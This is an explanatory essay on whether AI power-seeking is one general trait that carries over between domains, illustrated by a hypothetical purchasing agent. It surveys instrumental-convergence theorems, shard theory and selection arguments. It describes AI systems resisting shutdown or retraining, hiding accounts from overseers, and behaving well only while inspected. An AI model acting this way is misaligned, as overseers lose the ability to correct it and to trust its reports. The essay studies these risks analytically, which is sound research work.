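# Whether power-seeking is one general trait that carries over from one domain to another

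## The claim and the terms it depends on

In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the means to affect what happens. These means can be money, computing capacity, information, access to other systems, or a position in which others follow its instructions. Researchers worry about power-seeking mainly because a system that seeks power might resist its overseers, the people entitled to instruct, correct, retrain or shut it down.

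Some arguments for that worry start from the premise that companies and armies want AI systems that come out ahead in settings such as negotiations, advertising markets or conflicts, and that training and competition will supply them. They conclude that a system inclined to gain the upper hand over rivals will also try to gain it over its operators. This conclusion assumes that power-seeking is one general trait that carries over between settings such as markets, offices and war games. It could instead be a collection of separate habits, each specific to one setting, that share a name, or a symptom of something broader, such as a ruthless character.

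The word "power" has several meanings in this literature. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and uses it to mean whatever helps many different agents pursue many different aims, with money as his first example. More concretely, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes through resources, information, position or force. Bales also separates power-to, the capacity to do many things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. The two don't always go together. A general can command enormous means and still retire when the ministry orders it, and an AI system might likewise accumulate resources without opposing anyone's power over it.

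*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes a narrower definition of power-seeking from Carlsmith, which covers only active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways that the designers did not intend. Under that definition, an agent that squeezes suppliers on its employer's orders is not seeking power. The argument that power-seeking carries over from markets to overseers needs the wider definition, because it moves from power-seeking that the employer wants to power-seeking that the employer does not want.

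There is also a technical limit on labelling behaviour this way. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent that maximises its expected utility in a tree of choices and chance events. He proves that no notion of power useful for most final goals can rank every set of options. So in many situations, we can't tell which choice is power-seeking without knowing the agent's goals. He expects the notion to be more predictive when an agent can gain absolute or near-absolute power, which is not the case in most experiments.

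### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Competition selects AI systems that gain power in some domain.
2. Such systems acquire a disposition to gain power in that domain.
3. The disposition is general, so it also appears in domains where nobody trained or selected the system.
4. Control by overseers is one more limit on a system's power.
5. The system will therefore resist its overseers.

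A domain is a kind of setting with its own means and rules, such as a market, an election, a war game or an office. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, and it may be general or limited to some settings. It differs from a skill, which is an ability to do something well and doesn't imply a wish to do it. For example, a locksmith can open the neighbours' doors without wanting to. Selection means keeping the systems that score best on some measure and discarding the rest, through training, market choice or breeding.

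No single text seems to set out all five steps. The nearest is probably Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which defends the first two. Hendrycks borrows the biologist Richard Lewontin's account, on which natural selection needs only variation among individuals, some resemblance between generations, and different rates of propagation. AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions, since firms use many models, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever works. An agent that gains more influence and resources serves its owner better, so more firms adopt it. Looser constraints also help, because an agent under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one under the rule "never break the law", and will generally outperform it. Hendrycks also describes agents that manipulate their overseers into granting them more freedom, but only in a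 story he labels hypothetical, where the traits that win markets are the same ones that later erode human control.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a different mechanism. Training searches through a huge number of possible policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to obtain influence. Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would find such a policy, though he finds it very plausible that this would happen by default. In Hendrycks's account, power comes from being good at the job, but the policy Christiano describes does good work because it already seeks influence. If he is right, steps 2 and 3 happen together, because the influence it seeks was never tied to one setting.

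Both steps have critics. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, holds that language models lack any intrinsic motivation for self-preservation, dominance or competition over resources. Organisms have such drives because they must keep themselves going or die, he argues, while a language model takes its goals from the user's prompt. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, accept that selection is at work but question what it favours. In their mathematical model, each copy of an AI system either uses some of its resources to help people or uses them all to replicate itself. Copies of one system share weights and infrastructure, so they tend to fail together, and people then decide which to restore. If people restore the helpful ones first, selection can favour helpfulness even though it leaves fewer resources for replication. This advantage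 disappears when people cannot tell which copies helped them, or when systems can restore themselves. Strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can even favour the appearance of compliance. So step 1 holds under some conditions of competition and fails under others, depending largely on how accurately people can judge the systems they are selecting.

The best defence of step 3 is a mechanism that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls intrinsification, in which a means becomes an end. People first want money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. Similarly, if gaining power keeps coinciding with reward, an AI system under reinforcement learning might come to pursue power in general, beyond the kinds of control its task required. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts this as a further reason such a system might try to wrest control from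 humans. It also calls the section that introduces the mechanism its most speculative, and ties this kind of change in goals to systems that keep adapting after their initial training.

Step 4 is nearly true by definition, because whoever can shut a system down limits what it can bring about. Tarsney accordingly treats survival, resources and information as contributions to power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists overseers, the humans who might turn a system off or modify its goals, among the things a sufficiently capable system might try to control. Christiano illustrates step 5 with an automated law-enforcement system that seizes resources and tries to defend itself when people detect its bad behaviour and attempt to decommission it.

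The main dispute is over step 3 and the inference from step 3 to step 5. Even if competition produces formidable bargainers that consistently bargain for advantage, it doesn't follow that they will treat the people who run them in any particular way. A general desire for power might be weak compared with a well-trained habit of following instructions. Resistance is also risky, and a system that wants power may do better by obeying. In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems gain influence early on by making themselves useful and looking innocuous. Bales takes the possibility of a takeover seriously enough to work out its consequences, but guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

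### How training produces a disposition

Most of the evidence comes from language models, and what training does to them bears directly on step 2. Developers first pretrain a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, on a very large amount of text. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text in almost any voice, including a swindler's. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as several thousand polite and accurate replies.

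In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards instead of examples to imitate. The model tries something, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. The score can come from people or from a program that checks, for example, whether some code runs or how much money a deal made. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the working assumption that developers follow the common recipe of pretraining a model and then applying reinforcement learning with a reward function derived from human feedback. The finished model becomes an agent when someone connects it to email, a payment system or other software and lets it carry out its own plans.

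Reinforcement learning is thus a form of selection that acts only on behaviour. Two systems that bargain equally well earn the same reward, whatever internal process produces the bargaining. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the inside of a model as a set of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions and gain or lose influence through selection. Particular contexts can activate a pattern. For example, a robot might have a routine for grabbing litter that runs only when litter appears in the middle of its field of view. If selection strengthens a pattern together with its trigger, the resulting disposition can be strong but never appear outside the setting that triggers it. High scores in one domain are not enough to tell whether this has happened.

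### The purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer fine-tunes a language model to buy its parts, using reinforcement learning with the firm's profit margin as the reward. The agent has the passwords to the ordering system, permission to make payments up to a limit, and a record of what every supplier has charged. It learns to forecast prices, conceal how urgently the firm needs a component, threaten to switch suppliers, and sign contracts that leave suppliers dependent on the firm. The finance department then asks it to hand over its accounts and accept retraining for other work, a request unlike anything in its training.

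Transfer refers to what the agent carries over from the market, which might include three things. One is ability. The agent plans well, so it can foresee what will happen once it gives up the passwords, and it could use that foresight to delay the handover or to make it orderly. Ngo and colleagues distinguish ability from goals precisely for agents that plan with two learned components. The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state of the world from the last state and the action taken. The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), estimates how much reward a state brings. A transition model that works in offices as well as in markets makes the agent more competent in offices, but the reward model determines whether losing the accounts lowers the reward the agent expects. If the reward model is faulty, better prediction can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently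 towards the wrong goal.

Tactics can also transfer. Evasive first answers worked with suppliers, so the agent might give the finance department an evasive first answer about what the accounts contain. That would be serious, because it would be a false or misleading statement to an overseer. But any resistance to oversight would be a side effect of a habit. The agent would be just as likely to evade when it had nothing to lose, and a second, more direct question might well end the evasion.

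A motive can also transfer. Here, a motive is whatever makes a system's choices lean towards a certain result across different means of getting it, and it doesn't imply feelings. If the agent carries over a motive for control, it will count losing the accounts against a plan, and it will have a use for both planning and bluffing. If one way of keeping the accounts is blocked, it will look for another. Once step 4 has put the overseers among the limits on control, only transfer of motive leads to step 5 by itself. Ability and tactics make an agent better at resisting, or make it look as if it is resisting, but they don't give it a reason to resist.

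Ngo and colleagues describe a small experiment in a toy environment where agents earned reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, but the agent still competently collected keys, most of which were now useless. This resembles intrinsification, since a means had become a goal. However, the agent was seeking keys in a world almost identical to the one it had trained in, so the result is no evidence that it would have hoarded anything else.

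If the purchasing agent refused retraining, that would not by itself prove a motive for power either. An agent that cares only about margin might refuse because it expects retraining to lower the margin. Its reason would be instrumental, meaning that it wants something because it helps with another goal. The thesis of instrumental convergence is that very many goals give an agent such reasons. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves a version of this thesis for certain mathematical environments in which an agent can be shut down. Because an agent can resist for instrumental reasons without a general desire for power, an experimenter who sees it refuse still has to find out why.

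The three main views lead to different predictions about how the agent will respond to the finance department's request. If power-seeking is one general disposition, the agent will try to keep the accounts and avoid retraining by any means the office offers. If the disposition stays tied to the setting in which the agent learned it, the agent will hand everything over as readily as it would have before it met a supplier. If the agent carries over a character, its response will depend on what sort of buyer the training produced. A cheat will resist and also misbehave where no power is at stake, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment, while a hard but honest bargainer will comply.

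### Two ways of measuring

Experiments on such questions produce thousands of transcripts, far more than people can read carefully, so researchers often use an LLM judge. This is a second large language model that reads each transcript and scores it against written criteria, for instance from 0 to 10 for how far the agent tried to keep control. A judge is fast and cheap, but it can be wrong in the same direction every time, so it helps to compare a sample of its scores with those of human raters. If the transcript contains only talk, even an accurate score is weak evidence of a motive. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* notes that language models might express a desire for power merely because their training data contains similar text.

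Researchers compute a steering direction from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. They average the activations for many texts that show some behaviour, then subtract the average for similar texts that do not. Adding the resulting direction to the activations while the model runs makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely. If a direction derived from power-seeking in supplier negotiations also made a model refuse to give up command in a war game, that would suggest that the two behaviours share some internal mechanism. It would not show that the mechanism is specific to power, since a direction for dishonesty or aggression could have the same effect.

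## The case for one general disposition

People who expect a power-seeking system to seek power in every domain have offered three arguments. The first is that power is useful for nearly everything, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to want it. The second is that training on many tasks could lead a system to want power for its own sake, not just as a means. The third is that competition in markets favors systems that seek influence wherever they operate. Only the second and third arguments can support step 3, the claim that the disposition is general, because they are about the system itself, while the first is about its circumstances.

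### Power helps with most goals

The argument from usefulness is usually called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro described a set of basic drives of AI systems in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. In the passage that Tarsney quotes, Bostrom holds that certain things would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", where a final goal is something the agent values for its own sake. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these things. The usual examples are survival, resources, information, better reasoning, open options and keeping one's present goals. Most of these are forms of power, which Carlsmith calls useful "almost by definition". An agent can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, and an agent that wants many paperclips can expect fewer of them if someone changes what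 it wants.

Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes the two. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He also asks how much power an agent would pursue. Most people want a salary, few would steal for money, and very few want to rule the world, yet arguments for catastrophe require agents that would permanently disempower humanity. So money can be useful in every part of Thorstad's life without making him greedy in any of them. An AI system with no competing values, or only weak ones, would behave differently, but we can't tell from the usefulness of money whether a system is like that.

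Tarsney tries to state exactly when the usefulness of power predicts behaviour. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. He imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules no goal out. Such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, because it gives nothing up and may gain. If that position extends the less powerful one in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will take a small risk to get it.

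Survival roughly fits this model. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and if it had survived, it could have had much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can ignore what it learns. But Tarsney concedes that few real choices fit, because most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open. If the purchasing agent from the previous section gets a second password and loses nothing, its set of lotteries grows. If it keeps the accounts by defying the finance department, it loses whatever the department would have trusted it with afterwards. Neither set of lotteries then contains the other, and the result no longer applies. Tarsney also tries a looser comparison that allows outcomes to be relabelled, so that what matters is how wide a range of outcomes the agent can reach, not which ones. On that measure, a random agent is at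 least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, but in some cases the two choices are equally likely.

### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose lead author is Alexander Turner, measures power with a number. Its setting is a Markov decision process, a model that lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A reward function R gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The POWER of a state s is

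POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*_R(s, γ) is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in s and acts optimally for R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. E_R is the average over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it starts in, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well on average across the goals it might have.

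Suppose an agent must choose one of four end states and will stay in it for good. One is shutdown. In the others it runs a warehouse, a delivery fleet or an office. Draw the reward of each state independently and evenly from the numbers between 0 and 1. Each state has the same chance of getting the highest number, so the best state lies outside shutdown three times in four. Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A position from which the agent can still pick any of the three working states has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (The probability and the POWER measure different things. They are equal here only because the draws are uniform.)

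The argument doesn't depend on random draws. If any four different numbers are assigned to the four states, 18 of the 24 possible assignments put the highest number on a state other than shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* uses "most" reward functions in this sense, to mean most rearrangements of any given set of rewards. Its theorems extend the count to larger environments. Roughly, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the second. Shutdown usually offers a single future, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid immediate death, even though most of the reward functions considered look nothing like the game's score.

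The result depends heavily on how patient the agent is. Suppose the agent has to pass through a corridor to reach the three working states. If it cares only about its next step, it compares the corridor's reward with shutdown's, and the odds that it avoids shutdown fall to even. For very patient agents, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* conjectures, without proof, that optimal behaviour tends to include accumulating resources at other agents' expense. The result also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal included is to reach shutdown, shutdown has the highest POWER.

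Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same counting method to challenge the argument. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states, the warehouse, fleet and office stay as they were, and rewards are drawn as before, the best state lies in Dreamland 97 times in 100. If that prediction is sound, engineers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all 97 states are much alike and value them alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the three-to-one odds against shutdown are unreliable too.

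The count therefore depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. The differences between states that matter are the ones an agent cares about, and we can't identify those by counting.

Dreamland doesn't affect Tarsney's simplest case, because the agent in that case gives up nothing by taking the wider position. But it does weaken any estimate, based on counting alone, of how likely an agent is to resist shutdown.

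### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real systems rarely act optimally, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that they do in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, and ask only whether someone can redirect a decision procedure by changing its settings. In their version of Pac-Man, the agent can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Whenever a set of values makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with either the cherry's or the apple's gives a set that favours survival. A procedure is retargetable if each setting that leads to one group of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that lead to another group. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many rearrangements then lead to the second group as to the first.

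The result covers some quite crude procedures. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has five possible first moves, including going down a ladder. Across rearrangements of the rewards, an agent that tries moves at random, learns their rewards and then repeats the best one is four times as likely to settle on one of the other moves as on the ladder. The result doesn't cover a procedure that goes down the ladder whatever its settings, which Turner and Tadepalli call stubborn. Developers would like to build an agent that accepts shutdown whatever its other goals, and such an agent would be stubborn in this sense.

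Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will also be more retargetable, meaning that developers can point them at many goals. But developers can also point such methods at compliance. Thorstad objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, and so describe what might happen if nobody used any judgement. He allows that choosing good rewards may well be hard, but says that this needs a separate argument.

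*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

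Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or avoid it. In their proof, they take any compatible goal that favours shutdown and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly. Neither state occurred in training, so the altered goal fits the training record equally well. Under the altered goal, the agent can keep collecting the higher reward by staying in operation, so it avoids shutdown. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that oppose it, so n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This share is again three-quarters with three such states, and it is 99 per cent with 99.

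Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions the proof needs. The agent learns a goal, which training picks at random from the compatible set. States and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, and the agent is patient. The agent also can't get back from the new situation to any state it met in training. The proof depends most on the random pick, but developers start from a model trained on a vast amount of human text, and nothing suggests that further training makes all compatible goals equally likely. The last assumption is also doubtful for an office agent, whose work after a handover would resemble its earlier work in many ways.

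*The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a cost that doesn't depend on an agent's goal, notes that these proofs describe idealised agents, whether optimal or, in Krakovna and Kramar's case, training-compatible. It leaves open the empirical question of whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost. Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't necessarily try to maximise reward. Reward changes the network during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new settings.

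Thorstad's further objection applies to all arguments from rearranged goals. If an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and no other state more than 2, it will choose shutdown. Most rearrangements of its values would make it choose something else, but it acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this to his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. The reverse preference is a rearrangement of his values, but he doesn't think he avoided it by luck. The comparison is persuasive for an agent whose training included substantial moral instruction and many examples of accepting correction. It is less persuasive for the purchasing agent if its fine-tuning rewarded only margin.

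### Incentives and appetites

All these theorems concern incentives in an environment. They show that, given certain options, many goals favour keeping more of them, whereas a disposition stays with the agent when the options change. In Krakovna and Kramar's result, n counts the states that the agent can reach from the new situation, regardless of any earlier supplier negotiations. If an agent that learned to sort holiday photographs replaced the purchasing agent in the same office, under the same assumptions, the share of goals that give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown would be the same. If the theorem applies, it predicts that both agents will resist shutdown, and training in a competitive market doesn't change that prediction.

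An agent could therefore seek power in many domains without any general appetite for it. Suppose a firm asks an agent to arrange deliveries on Monday, run an advertising campaign on Tuesday and organise a software project on Wednesday. The agent asks for a bigger budget each time, because each job goes better with more money. It would behave the same way on those three days whether it had a separate instrumental reason for each request or a general appetite for control. The difference would appear on Thursday, when the firm asks it to wind up an old project and close the accounts. An agent with separate instrumental reasons would close them, since open accounts no longer help with anything it is doing, while one with a general appetite for control would look for a reason to keep one open.

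How much an agent will give up for power doesn't separate the two cases either. Tarsney's agents don't want power for its own sake, but they will take risks to get it when it serves their goals well enough. It is more telling when an agent keeps acquiring power after it has stopped being useful, as the agent in the toy environment did when it kept collecting keys.

A single lasting goal can also look like a general appetite for power. If the purchasing agent keeps the goal of raising the firm's margin when it moves to other work, it has a use for money, information and freedom from interference wherever these affect the margin. But it would give up power if doing so raised the margin, and it would not seek power that didn't affect it.

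So instrumental convergence can lead to step 5 without step 3. Resistance that arises this way is no less dangerous, but the risk then depends on the system's goals, its competing values and its chances of success. Its record of winning in markets matters only as evidence about those factors.

### When a means becomes an end

The argument from learning holds that a model could come to want power for its own sake, through a process called intrinsification. Ngo and colleagues assume that developers fine-tune one model on a wide range of computer-based tasks, which could make this happen on a large scale. Suppose the tasks include trading shares, selling advertisements, managing software projects and negotiating leases. The rules and opponents differ, but a larger budget, wider access and fewer interruptions help in nearly all of them. The model could learn a separate habit for each task, or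 it could learn to value control in general and seek it in every task.

Ngo and colleagues expect trained models to plan towards internally represented goals that extend beyond their fine-tuning tasks. A model plans in this sense if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes the model favours. The model needn't have a separate component for its goals, because a single network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly. As evidence that networks can represent outcomes robustly, Ngo and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a chess-playing program that learned concepts human players use, such as king safety. King safety matters only in chess, so the example is better evidence that networks learn such representations than that the resulting goals are broad. Ngo and colleagues also say that how far networks plan in this way without an explicit planning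 component is an important open question.

Such a goal might not need the continued adaptation that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes, since Ngo and colleagues assume for simplicity that training stops before deployment. If a broad goal can form under that assumption, a system could already have a general tendency to seek control when it is first deployed.

To apply such an appetite to its overseers, the model would also have to recognise that they limit its control. Ngo and colleagues call the relevant skill situational awareness. A model with this skill can use its knowledge that it is a machine-learning system, along with what it knows about how people train it and what behaviour its supervisors look for. The same skill would help it behave well whenever it expected a check, and penalties might then teach it to misbehave more subtly. Good behaviour under test is therefore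 weak evidence against a hidden appetite, though it is not evidence for one.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about capable systems from the key-collecting agent. He argues that systems have fewer ways to generalise wrongly as they encounter a broader range of environments. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests unopened, and it explained why that would be a mistake. It also refused to infect people with tumours to cure cancer faster. These answers show that the model understands what people want, but they are weaker evidence of what would motivate it to act. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

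Both sides appeal to variety in training, which could teach a model that control is useful everywhere or teach it when control is useful and when it isn't. The result probably depends on whether the tasks ever separate control from reward. If gaining control raises the score in every task, a model that seeks control for its own sake can score the same as one that seeks it only to finish the job. If many tasks reward the model for returning unspent money, closing accounts or stopping when told, a general tendency to seek control lowers its score, and training works against that tendency. Even then, shard theory would predict a patchwork, because it holds that training builds many motives that are activated by particular contexts. A defender of the general tendency can reply that a situationally aware model would return the money only to pass the test, but this requires the tendency to have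 formed before the training that would have discouraged it.

### Selection across markets

Hendrycks applies the argument from selection to whole populations of AI systems. He argues that selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others, and that artificial agents may likewise persist better if they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. This could favour a general disposition if the same model competes in many markets. A firm may use one model to buy parts, place advertisements and deal with customers, and keep or replace it according to its overall results. A trait that helps a little in all three jobs could do better than one that helps a lot in only one. Selection can also change traits that nobody chose, which animal breeders call a correlated response.

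However, a system can be selfish in this argument without having a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts as selfish any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI system that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. That system may have no tendency to seek influence. Selection for selfish traits in this sense could erode human control over many years without producing any system that seeks power across domains.

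The people who select agents also treat an agent's power over others differently from its power over them. A manufacturer that finds its purchasing agent pressuring suppliers will probably renew the contract, but it will probably cancel if it finds the agent hiding accounts from the finance department. As long as firms can detect both kinds of behaviour, competition favours agents that are hard on outsiders and compliant with their owners, which is the opposite of what step 5 predicts.

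Firms can't always detect both. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that reproduce and evolve. Some evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. A market with poor inspection could similarly favour purchasing agents that keep proper accounts only while they are being inspected. Such agents would evade their overseers, but like the organisms, they might have acquired only a specific response to being tested and no wider interest in power.

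## The case for dispositions tied to their setting

A model could learn to seek power in one setting without learning anything about power in general. On this view, training produces many separate habits, each triggered only by something familiar. An agent that corners suppliers has learned how to treat suppliers, and how it treats the finance department depends on other parts of its training. The main support for this view comes from how rewards change a neural network.

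### What a reward strengthens

Alexander Turner explains in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) why a trained system needn't pursue reward. His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and that reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. A desire for reward grows stronger only if it was one of those thoughts.

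For language models, we can write the process down. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times and the training procedure compares the attempts. Attempt i, with reward R_i, gets an advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and the standard deviation are taken over all the attempts. For each piece of text a that the model wrote in attempt i, the procedure then moves the weights θ roughly in proportion to

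A_i × ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s).

Here s is everything the model had read and written up to that point, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability it gave to a. The gradient ∇_θ is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. A positive advantage raises the probability of a after s, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the purchasing agent negotiates with the same supplier four times. Twice it hides that the firm is about to run out of a part, gets the low price and earns a reward of 1. Twice it admits the shortage and earns 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 1/2, so the advantages are +1 for hiding the shortage and −1 for admitting it, and the agent becomes more likely to hide the shortage when a supplier asks how soon the firm needs the part. The update strengthens whichever process led the agent to hide the shortage, whether that was planning based on the predicted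 effect on the price or imitating sales dialogues from its pretraining.

When all four attempts succeed, their scores all equal the mean, so the procedure has nothing to strengthen. If a few narrow habits win every negotiation, the reward therefore does not push the model to replace them with a general desire for control. This seems to me the best argument for expecting narrow habits, though it is weaker early in training, when a model with a general desire for control might find the winning moves sooner.

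The same mathematics also shows how a habit could spread. To a first approximation, an update on reply a in situation s changes the log-probability of another reply b in another situation t in proportion to

A_i × [∇_θ log π_θ(b | t) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)].

The product in brackets is large when the two replies depend on the same weights in the same way. If answering a supplier and answering the finance department rely on separate patterns, the product is close to zero, and learning to bargain has little effect on behaviour in the office. But if both answers rely on one pattern for keeping sensitive facts from whoever is asking, learning to be evasive with the supplier also increases evasiveness with the finance department. Turner expects networks to learn most easily by extending patterns they already have. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear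 may learn to run from large furry animals in general.

### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, developed these ideas into shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes human values as influences on decisions, which Turner and Pope call shards. In this theory, reinforcement forms shards and particular contexts activate them. For example, when a friend's smile triggers reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and the person gradually acquires a friendship shard. In an episode of the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope was asked whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless, coherent optimiser or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

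Shards can become broader. David Udell's *Shard Theory* describes a baby who reaches for a lollipop when a bright red disk appears in the middle of its vision. If crying happens to bring the lollipop within reach, reinforcement strengthens both the crying and the reaching, which link into a longer routine that responds to more kinds of input. The theory does not specify how broad a shard will become, and its proponents had no precise definition of a shard when they introduced the theory. It is therefore better at suggesting experiments than at predicting what a particular large model will do.

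Turner also objects to the common inference that if we select agents for X, we get agents that pursue X. Step 2 of the argument for general power-seeking relies on this inference. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce organisms that aim to do this. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the purchasing agent's margin rises whenever suppliers become dependent, prices fall and contracts get signed, then an agent attached to any one of these could earn the highest margin, and the firm that keeps it won't know which attachment it has selected.

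Turner limits his argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a separate model that predicts the consequences of actions. He thinks that AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches possible futures for the highest total reward, would pursue reward. He also thinks the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation consists of such search. The pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees about the scope, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question that another reader posted in response to Turner's essay. If the purchasing agent chooses plans by predicting their reward, as the planning agents in Ngo and colleagues' discussion do, it might seek control wherever it predicts that control will increase its reward.

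### The purchasing agent's habits

If the agent is made of shards, it might have learned three habits in training: hiding urgency when a supplier asks about deadlines, threatening to leave when a price rises, and proposing a long contract when a supplier looks weak. The finance department's request to hand over the accounts mentions no supplier, price or contract, so it triggers none of them. The agent then relies on what it learned in earlier fine-tuning about instructions from its employer, and hands everything over.

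But suppose the finance department instead offers to let the agent keep one account if it gives up the others by Friday. This looks like a negotiation, so it might trigger the agent's bargaining habits. The agent could then haggle with its overseers even if it has no desire for power over them. Habits tied to a setting are therefore safe only if their triggers don't occur in the agent's dealings with its overseers.

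The reward can also make the agent value power directly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. If the manufacturer adds a bonus for every exclusive contract, the agent may learn to tie suppliers down even when it costs the firm money. The agent would then value one kind of power as an end, but this habit too could stay limited to suppliers.

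A shard can also pursue a narrow aim across many settings. Turner imagines a robot that learned to put trash away and does so in many situations. He expects it not to press its own reward button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead of the trash. Pope comments that the robot would probably want control over the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. The robot might therefore resist its overseers for an instrumental reason, even though it has no general desire for power.

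### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to avoid building such robots. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task and return a result. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection can eventually cover everything a general agent could do. People can combine services for a large project without giving any one of them a lasting goal in the world.

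The manufacturer could divide its purchasing agent into four services. One forecasts prices, a second drafts offers, a third checks contracts and a fourth makes the payments that a manager approves. None of them holds the accounts for long or has any use for them after finishing its task. To change something, the finance department replaces one service and leaves the others running. A service that had learned to press hard for a low price would have few opportunities to press anyone other than suppliers.

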